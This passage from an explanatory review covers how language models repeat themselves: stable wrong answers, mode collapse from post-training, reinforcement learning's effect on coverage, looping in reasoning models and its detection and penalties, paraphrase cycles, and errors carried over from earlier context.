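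Their own follow-up supports this. They drew 15 answers per question from three models on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Agreement between the answers predicted failure much better than the uncertainty within one answer did (about 0.78 against 0.42 on the same scale). This was true of all three models, including Gemma4-31B, which they had classified as committed. On many of the questions Gemma4-31B failed, its answers must therefore have disagreed with each other, which would not happen with a stable wrong answer.

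Under persistent uncertainty, fresh attempts should vary more, which gives a verifier or a vote different answers to choose from. Neither helps much when the model gives many different wrong answers, as Gemini did for 19 times 264.

### Many valid answers, one usual output

Mode collapse is harder to measure than a wrong answer, because there is no answer key for how varied the outputs should be. In the best-known attempt, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, picked 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times at temperature 1.

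Jiang and colleagues used embeddings to compare meanings automatically. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity score is close to 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction, and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers to the request had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers to different requests. Answers from different models were also very similar, so switching models may not break the repetition.

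Much of the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 comes from the choice of comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. When they measured pairs of such answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

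Some concentration remained after this correction. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 in a run with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the comparison with unrelated requests as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues counted ideas directly instead of relying on embeddings. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. In 2,150 answers from the original study, *Artificial Hivemind*, the share was 90.2%. That paper had described two clusters, river and weaver, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of those answers. The rest used a wide range of rarer comparisons.

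It is unknown whether people would do any better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and excluded them. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that returns to it may be reproducing a human habit. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tested.

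Requests for a random choice need no human baseline, because the correct distribution is known. If a model is asked to pick one of several options with equal probability, each should appear equally often. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that more than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some requests, the top option's logit led by more than 14. Under softmax at temperature 1, that gives odds of more than e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million to 1. At temperature 2, the odds would still be about 1,100 to 1.

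Mode collapse also occurs with more ordinary requests than picking at random. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, 120 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and general questions. They used embeddings to group each prompt's answers by meaning. On 73 of the prompts, at least 95% of the answers fell into one group. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened with the same framing and differed only in which considerations they listed.

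The answers varied so little that more attempts gave the user almost nothing to choose from. Sampling up to 64 answers and returning the most central one from the largest group raised the average quality score by at most 0.30 on a ten-point scale, in this model and two others of similar size.

The count of 73 probably overstates how many prompts produced only one idea. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that their method groups answers that share a template even when the content differs. For example, two essays on buying a horse can stress different costs within the same outline. Their grouping rule also adapts to how spread out each prompt's answers are, so a single odd answer can make all the others look like one group. They repeated the analysis with a fixed threshold and reached the same conclusion.

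*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite of mode collapse in some combinations of model and dataset, where outputs are more varied than they should be.

### How training concentrates the answers

A language model first learns to predict text. For each token in its training data, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a fraction p(y) of the relevant texts continue with y, the average loss is

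−Σ p(y) log q(y)

which is smallest when q(y) = p(y) for every continuation. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the frequencies in its data. If 80% of the texts that compare time to something choose a river, so would 80% of the model's metaphors. A misconception that appears more often than the correct statement can become a stable wrong answer in the same way.

A model trained only to predict text copies an imbalance without exaggerating it. The exaggeration seems to come mostly from the later training that turns this base model into a chatbot. Ahmed and Elafifi measured the share of answers in the largest group for both versions of the 3B Qwen model, and the median was 0.38 for the base model and 0.97 for the chat model. The comparison is imperfect because the base model also wrote much worse answers and received the prompts in a different format.

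Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the examples come from far fewer sources. Several chatbots are known for stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, another team traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

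Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate versions. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's figure:

| Version of Olmo 3 | After fine-tuning on examples | Change from preference training | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
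|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | −4 points | +4 points | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | −23 points | −5 points | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 points | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety by learning from 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, was trained further on examples from more sources, and regained some of that variety. Turning off the written reasoning in the Think models lowered their accuracy on hard tasks but didn't restore the variety, so the reasoning format had not narrowed the answers.

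Some of this loss is desirable, since a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. On story writing, the trained models were much less varied than the base model but won more than 97% of pairwise comparisons with it. The training therefore helps a reader who wants one good story but makes it harder to get ten different ones.

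In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to be more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse to people's tendency to prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarizes their evidence that annotators favour answers to which the base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

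A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Preference training typically seeks high rewards while penalizing departures from the starting model. If the starting model gives answer y the probability π₀(y), the reward is r(y) and the penalty has strength β, the best solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Now suppose the reward is the answer's true quality u(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, α log π₀(y). Substituting this gives

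π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β)

When two answers are equally good, the quality terms cancel, and training raises the original odds between them to the power 1 + α/β. If the starting model splits 60 to 40, a power of 5 makes the split 88 to 12, and a power of 10 makes it 98 to 2. This is the same arithmetic as lowering the temperature, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve this, because even a perfect estimate of annotators' preferences would include their taste for the familiar. Zhang and colleagues propose having the model write out several answers with their probabilities.

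But typicality bias can't be the only cause, because the Think version of Olmo 3 had lost 62% of its variety before preference training began. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, on the other hand, cites a study in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and preference training removed it. When variety disappears seems to depend on the data used at each stage of training.

### Whether reinforcement learning shrinks coverage

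Developers often finish training with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This should fix stable wrong answers, and on average it raises accuracy greatly. But it may also stop the model from finding correct solutions that it used to find only occasionally.

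Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how that could happen. In a common version of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes eight attempts per problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the average of the eight. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the problem provides no direct signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability θ, all eight fail with probability (1 − θ)⁸, which is 43% at θ = 10% and 92% at θ = 1%.

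Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights and makes the model more confident in general, so a rare correct solution may become even rarer before training has reinforced it often enough. If θ, the chance of success on each attempt, falls from 1% to 0.01%, a user's chance of at least one success in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times on competition mathematics and compared it with the base model on separate problems from the same collection. The table gives coverage, averaged over the three runs for the trained models:

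| Attempts per problem | Base model | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning more than doubled single-attempt accuracy, but its lead over the base model shrank with more attempts, and by 256 attempts the base model was ahead by 0.8 points. That gap is small, but all three trained models ended below the base model.

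Some problems changed more than the average suggests, in both directions. Zhou found that coverage at 256 attempts fell by 39 points on problems that the base model solved less than 10% of the time but had a reasonable chance of solving in 256 attempts. The number of problems the model lost is less clear. One of Zhou's tables lists 654 losses among these borderline problems, while another lists 201 among all problems, so the two tables can't describe the same set.

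Zhou's other results are evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always shrink coverage. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts, scoring 97.2% to the base model's 96.2% at 256 attempts. The anchored version in the table above also beat the base model throughout. It used ordinary training only on problems the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts, and on the others it penalized departures from the base model's probabilities. The loss of coverage therefore seems to depend on how developers apply the method, though Zhou tested only one model family.

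The Olmo 3 results point in the same direction. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept 93% of its variety, and in the Think version reinforcement learning slightly increased variety. It could still reduce variety on particular tasks, and on GSM8K it removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct version. But variety in meaning is not the same as coverage, because a model can lose ten ways of wording a correct solution without failing any more problems, or lose its only correct solution to a hard problem while its answers remain varied.

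High coverage may also overstate the base model's ability, since some of its rare correct answers may be lucky guesses of the kind Dragoi and colleagues warn about.

Someone who retries a handful of times is better off with the trained model in Zhou's experiment, which outperformed the base model at every number of attempts up to 64. The rare solutions matter to developers who run hundreds of attempts and check them with a verifier, and to users whose problem is one the model no longer solves after training.

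## Text loops within one answer

A text loop occurs within a single attempt, unlike stable wrong answers and mode collapse, which show up when a user compares several fresh attempts. The model writes a sentence, a table row or a string of digits, then repeats it, often until it reaches its length limit. Each copy makes another more likely, so the repetition can sustain itself even if it was unlikely at the start.

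A loop also wastes computing time. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a study of small models that transcribe scanned documents, found that one looping request can nearly double the computing time and cost of its whole batch of requests, because it occupies the server until it hits the limit.

### An old fault that came back

Ari Holtzman and colleagues brought loops wide attention in 2019 under the name "neural text degeneration". They showed that low temperatures and beam search (a method that looks for the most probable text overall) tend to produce generic, repetitive text, according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Holtzman and colleagues also introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 90%.

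Sean Welleck and colleagues tried to change the model itself. Their method, unlikelihood training, keeps the usual next-token training but also trains the model to assign lower probability to tokens that would repeat earlier text.

In 2022 Jin Xu and colleagues found that each repetition of a sentence makes the next one more probable. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurements to 200 repetitions in eleven newer open models. For a typical token, the odds of continuing the loop rose steeply over the first few copies and, in most models, kept rising slowly after that. By the end, the odds were about 400 to 1 in the model with the weakest effect and 66 million to 1 in the one with the strongest.

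Loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but they returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues point to the chains of thought these models learn from, which are full of backtracking and restatement and so give a model many chances to return to earlier text.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. The criterion has to be strict. Lowering the thresholds to 10 tokens and 10 appearances raises the rate for QwQ-32B at temperature 0 from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as an answer that kept using the same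 mathematical expression.

| Model | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The two OpenThinker3 models learned by imitating the written reasoning of a teacher model, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute most of the looping to errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training data and those the model learned.

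Looping also varies with problem difficulty. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, by contrast, looped more on problems they could solve. They often found the answer and then kept writing that they would now present it in plain text.

### When going back is easier to learn than going forward

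In one AIME problem, twelve letters are paired at random into six two-letter words, and the solver must find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the pairings. It then kept repeating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order and never got further.

Pipis and colleagues explain such loops with a proposition. Suppose that at a certain kind of point, the training texts restate something earlier with probability p = 0.3, and otherwise take the step that advances the solution. Restating looks much the same everywhere, but the right next step depends on the problem. Suppose also that there are n = 5 equally common types of problem, each with a different right step, and that the model can't tell the types apart. The best it can do is match the average frequencies. Each advancing step is right for one type in five, so it gets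 probability (1 − p)/n = 0.7/5 = 0.14, while restating keeps its 0.3.

Greedy decoding then restates every time, although the training texts moved forward in 70% of cases. This happens whenever p, the probability of restating, is greater than (1 − p)/n, the probability of each advancing step. With two types of problem (n = 2), each advancing step would get 0.35 and greedy decoding would take one of them, but with three or more it restates.

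The model goes back more often at lower temperatures. With these numbers, it restates 30% of the time at temperature 1, 48% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.2. If earlier restatements didn't affect later ones, a run of 20 would have a 12% chance at temperature 0.2 and almost no chance at temperature 1. A higher temperature helps the model leave the loop, but it doesn't improve the choice of next step, because the five advancing steps are as likely as each other at every temperature and only one of them is right.

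To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model to find its way through diagrams. In each diagram, a start point led to a junction with five paths, one of which ended at the goal. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise returned to the start. Choosing the right path at the junction was hard to learn, but returning to the start was easy.

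Under greedy decoding, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. It didn't loop on diagrams with shorter paths, where the choice was easier to learn. When the training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the model succeeded 72% of the time at temperature 1, but its answers averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly.

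### Errors that return at the same decision

A model can also loop by repeating a reasoning mistake. Another AIME problem asks how many eight-digit numbers using each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the digits in the even positions must sum to 18. It then left out the last digit, which is in an even position, and required the other three even-position digits to sum to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which is not available. The model identified the contradiction and started again, but it repeated the mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times.

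Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern with diagrams in which no choice was hard to learn. Each training walk picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if it was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20%, and the trained model was off by only a few percentage points. These small errors did harm because they persisted between visits to the junction. The most likely path was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding kept choosing it, and the model reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

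Much of the persistence must come from what the model had learned, rather than from feedback through the record that each visit to a path leaves in the context. The model's second-ranked option also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never chose it.

A higher temperature works far better against these loops. At the positive temperatures tested, the model succeeded about 99% of the time, and at temperature 1 its answers were as short as a perfect learner's. The underlying errors were small, so a little randomness was enough to outweigh them. Changing the training data also worked. When later visits in the training walks slightly favoured untried paths, greedy decoding never took the same path twice.

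These tasks are artificial, and Pipis and colleagues don't claim to have measured the two mechanisms separately in real reasoning models. The letter and digit problems resemble those mechanisms, but several causes probably act at once in a real chain of thought.

### Why a loop becomes harder to leave

Feedback makes either kind of loop worse. In another version of the diagram task, Pipis and colleagues made one in every 1,000 training walks go back and forth between the start and the junction forever. With these walks included, the probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas it stayed roughly constant without them.

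Bayes' rule shows why so few examples are enough. Suppose that one training text in 1,000 repeats a step endlessly, and that in the others each step is followed by a repetition 30% of the time. At first the endless texts hardly affect the prediction. But only 0.07% of the ordinary texts repeat six times in a row, so a text that has done so is more likely than not to be endless, and the probability of another repetition is about 70%. After ten repetitions it is above 99%. A model that has learned such data well will therefore assign a high probability to a long repetition continuing.

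*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside two reasoning models when they start to loop. The entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, fell abruptly towards zero, meaning that one token had almost all the probability. With each pass through the loop, the model's internal state at a given token also became more like its state at the same token one pass earlier, until the two were almost identical.

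Duan and colleagues link this to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Both models gave most of their attention to the beginning of the text and to the latest tokens, a pattern they call V-shaped. In their account, once the latest tokens are all copies, much of the model's attention goes to its own repetition, which makes another copy more likely. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that the attention pattern and the loops occur together.

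Sampling settings can remove every token that would end a loop. Chen and Wang point out that the probability that a loop continues is the product of the probabilities of continuing it at each token. Suppose a looping sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 95%. Sampling from the full distribution then produces another complete copy with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and 20 copies in a row with a probability of about 0.004%. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, the 95% token reaches the threshold by itself, so the software discards all the others. The loop then can't end unless the model's probabilities change.

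Chen and Wang measured this by feeding the eleven models text that already repeated up to 200 times. In 71 to 100% of the texts, depending on the model, top-p at 0.9 discarded every token that could have ended the repetition during the last ten repetitions. Sampling from the full distribution always left such a token available. If the software applies top-p before temperature, as llama.cpp does by default, raising the temperature can't bring back a token that top-p has already discarded.

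### Number loops and statement loops

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Some require long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places. Others require tracking many conditions, as in a puzzle about 30 people in a circle who are each either truthful or lying.

The calculations tend to cause number loops, in which the model repeats a string of digits. Chat and base models had these about as often as reasoning models. Statement loops, in which the model repeats whole sentences, occurred mostly in reasoning models. At temperature 0.6, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell into a statement loop on 45% of the LoopBench problems, compared with under 1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size.

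Some of the number loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues count repeated digits as a loop when the digits fill more than 500 tokens, reasoning that no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of their examples asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. The correct digits are 700 zeros, so their rule would count a correct answer as a loop if the model writes each digit as a separate token.

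Statement loops usually started after the model reached an impasse. It tried one correction after another, beginning more sentences with "Wait" or "But". Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of each answer into 200 groups according to the model's internal state. The answers began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied, and later repeated word for word.

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a related failure called doom looping, in which a model spends thousands of tokens revisiting and rephrasing one uncertain fact. A detector that looks for identical text would miss both doom looping and the early stage of the loops that Duan and colleagues describe.

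They used that early stage to predict loops. A simple classifier gives each sentence i a score xᵢ for how much the model's internal state resembles a loop, and the software keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. A single suspicious sentence adds little to the total, and normal sentences soon bring it back down, but a series of suspicious sentences makes it climb. The software raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. This method, called cumulative sum (CUSUM), is a standard way to detect a lasting change in a noisy signal.

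Across eight models, the alarm came before the repetition in 64 to 76% of looping answers, typically 40 or 50 sentences ahead. It also went off in 24 to 34% of normal answers. That would be a serious drawback in practice because most real answers don't loop, whereas the test used similar numbers of looping and normal answers. If one answer in 20 loops, and a detector catches 76% of loops but raises a false alarm on 28% of normal answers, about one in eight of its alarms will be correct.

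After an alarm, the software can insert an instruction to conclude and give the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning in 88% of cases when the instruction came before a statement loop had begun, and in 80% when it came after. Duan and colleagues didn't report how many of the resulting answers were correct.

### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that within a family, larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between looping and size. Most of this disagreement disappears when their results for LoopBench are split by type of loop, here at temperature 0.6:

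| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |

Statement loops, in which sentences repeat, became rarer as model size increased in both families. In Qwen3, number loops became more common with size, so the total did not improve. The AIME problems that Pipis and colleagues used rarely produce number loops, so their results mostly concern statement loops. Comparisons between families are also harder to interpret, because training matters at least as much as size. For example, Qwen3-8B had far fewer statement loops than the distilled 32B model.

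The decoding settings also differed. Duan and colleagues applied a mild repetition penalty to all the open models, while Pipis and colleagues applied none. This may partly explain why the distilled 32B model looped on only 10% of AIME problems in the Duan study, at temperature 0.1, and 37% in the Pipis study, at temperature 0. The 10% figure is also imprecise because it comes from 30 problems.

Other results mostly suggest that larger models loop less. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports fewer loops in larger models' failed attempts at AIME 2025. It defines a loop as a return to a line of reasoning that the model had already found to be wrong. However, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* found tight loops most visible in models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, not in the smaller ones it tested.

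Recent models still loop. In October 2026, Chen and Wang reported loops in 4.5% of answers from Qwen3.6-35B and 15.6% from the older Qwen3-4B. Both models answered the same prompts, many of which were chosen because they invite repetition. Duan and colleagues tested several commercial models and found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5 to 7% of LoopBench and never on AIME 2025. These two commercial models date from 2025, so their successors may loop at different rates.

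### What a fresh retry changes

At temperature 0, a fresh retry usually ends in the same loop, because rounding differences seldom matter once the model strongly favours going back. Pipis and colleagues cut off the answer to the letter problem just before its final loop and had the same model continue it five times with greedy decoding. All five continuations looped, but the model's teacher avoided the loop.

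A retry has a better chance of avoiding the loop at a higher temperature. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) examined models that reason about long stories and then review them against 14 criteria. Of 4,007 failures, 88.6% contained a loop in the reasoning. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the share of looping answers from 14.5% to 4.5%, but it also slightly lowered agreement with the reference scores.

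The 4.5% is an average, and loop rates, like success rates, differ between prompts. About 96% of these loops occurred in three of the 14 criteria, and all three involve listing things. A prompt that has caused one loop is therefore more likely than average to cause another.

How loop rates change with temperature also depends on the type of loop. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on LoopBench, Duan and colleagues found that statement loops fell from 61% of answers at temperature 0.1 to 4% at temperature 1, while number loops fell from 31% to 15%. In Phi-4-reasoning, number loops rose from 20% to 39%. The settings for discarding unlikely tokens changed along with the temperature, so these differences are not due to temperature alone.

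A higher temperature can prevent the loop, but the model may still not know how to continue. In the letter problem, Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from the point where the loop began. Only one contained any of the insights needed for a solution at temperature 0.7, and eight did at temperature 1. Across the AIME problems, the OpenThinker3 students wrote longer answers than their teacher even at temperatures where they rarely looped, as the diagram experiment would suggest.

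More randomness can also make answers worse overall, even when it stops the loops. Chen and Wang asked Llama-3.1-8B for structured output such as tables and lists. With the model's recommended settings, 54 of 360 answers looped until they reached the length limit. Sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1 eliminated these loops, but the average share of requested items that the answers contained fell from 66% to 47%.

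### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty discourages loops by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The simplest kind subtracts a fixed amount, which may be too little once a loop is established. Subtracting 3 divides the odds by e³, or about 20. If the odds of continuing the loop are 400 to 1, they drop to 20 to 1. That is still a probability of 95%, so top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes every token that would break the loop.

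Chen and Wang prove that, under mild conditions, a penalty that grows with each repetition will eventually end the loop. But some repetition is legitimate, and a penalty discourages that too. When Chen and Wang applied a growing penalty to every token that had already appeared, Llama-3.1-8B produced only 43% of the items requested in structured output. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports a similar problem with a stronger version of the common penalty that rescales logits. A setting of 1.15 reduced loops in several cases without affecting code. With a setting of 1.30, however, 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust program ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax.

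DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes only tokens that would extend an exact copy of earlier text, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy. To protect formatting, it restarts the length count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang showed that DRY can therefore fail to stop loops of short lines or database records, because no copy gets long enough for a large penalty. All 199 loops they found with DRY switched on had at most seven tokens between such marks.

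One remedy is to penalize a continuation according to how many times it has recurred, regardless of formatting. In 1,800 structured answers from five models, adding this penalty to DRY cut the number containing a loop from 167 to 34, and none of the 34 ran to the length limit. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points because derivations constantly reuse expressions. Using the count penalty without DRY avoided that loss, and only one of the 1,800 answers looped until it reached the length limit. The count penalty still interfered when users asked for exact copies of a text, though less than DRY did.

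Unlike penalties, training can change the model's own probabilities. Cardoso and colleagues used preference training with looping transcriptions as the rejected examples, which reduced the loop rate by up to 87.6%. Their two finished models looped on 0.4% and 0.2% of benchmark documents. Loops are easy to collect and label in a task as narrow as transcription, so the result may not carry over to open-ended reasoning.

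### Cycles across calls

Repetition can also develop over a series of separate calls, even when no single answer contains a loop. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds in total. The wording mostly settled into alternating between two versions, although most sentences can be phrased in many ways. Given a sentence about the US Senate filibuster, GPT-4o-mini switched between calling it a "safeguard" and a "protection", and changed the rest of the sentence to match.

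Wang and colleagues compared each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. The averages for English sentences ranged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text and its direct paraphrase typically scored about 0.32.

This probably happens because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is the model's most likely paraphrase of A, then A is also a valid paraphrase of B, and may well be the most likely one. The model is given only the latest version in each round, so nothing prevents it from returning to the one before. Translating back and forth between two languages produced similar cycles, as did repeatedly polishing a text.

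The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues raised the temperature, picked one of four prompts at random in each round, or alternated between four models. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms barely affected them, while swapping words around weakened them more. But the procedure itself favoured repetition, because in each round the researchers generated ten paraphrases and kept the most probable. Choosing one of the ten at random weakened the cycles.

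Wang and colleagues also gave the model the previous version along with the current one and required a paraphrase that differed from both. The model then settled into a cycle of three versions.

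## Earlier errors in the context

A model can repeat an error from an earlier answer because that answer is still in its context. This is a context-locked error, as distinct from a text loop, which develops within one answer. To detect a context-locked error, researchers have the same model answer the same question with and without the failed attempt in its context, and check whether the error is more common when the attempt is included.

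### Retrying with and without the failed program

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, made this comparison with errors that the models had produced themselves. Three small Qwen coding models attempted 378 short Python tasks. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight retries at temperature 0.8, and Verma varied what the prompt contained besides the task:

| Added to the prompt | Solved by 1.5B model | Solved by 3B model | Solved by 7B model |
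|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh retry) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and its test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 points lower when the context included the failed program and only a notice that it had failed. For the largest model, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With the failed program in the context, the models returned a nearly identical program in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% of fresh retries.

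The test output, which most users paste into the chat, gave no measurable improvement over the bare notice. It looks useful only when compared with no retry. The smallest model gained 12.2 points over that baseline with the test output, but it gained more with fresh retries.

Verma found that seeing the failed program hurt better models less, and suggests that this is because their failed programs are closer to being right. Part of the trend arises because better models fail fewer tasks at first, so they have fewer on which to lose points. The 1.3B version of DeepSeek-Coder lost 13.8 points and the 6.7B version lost 4.5, but as a share of the tasks each had failed at first, the losses were closer, at 17% and 11%.

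### Long contexts and deference to the user

Models also tend to become less accurate as the context gets longer, whatever it contains. Verma checked for this by adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt. The examples had no measurable effect, so the extra length did not cause the harm.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects over a much longer conversation. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one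 mistake didn't automatically make the following turns wrong.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of the history's length. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect. But when the history contained errors, accuracy fell in the large models too, and fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Self-conditioning is broader than a context-locked error, because the experiment shows that mistakes in general become more likely, not that the same mistake returns.

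Qwen3 models did much better when Sinha and colleagues turned on their written reasoning. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The models' chains of thought didn't refer to those answers, which this task allows because a model can always work out the total again from the words and the dictionary.

A decline in accuracy with output length is easy to mistake for self-conditioning. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models for long mechanical answers, such as a string with every letter shifted one place along the alphabet. As the strings got longer, the share of completely correct answers fell faster than a constant error rate per letter would predict. Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but they don't identify the mechanism.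 Earlier errors in the same string can't be the cause, because the probability of a completely correct string depends only on how often each letter is right when all the previous ones are right. The result is mainly evidence of a decline with length, although each reply contained ten strings, so errors in one might have affected the next.

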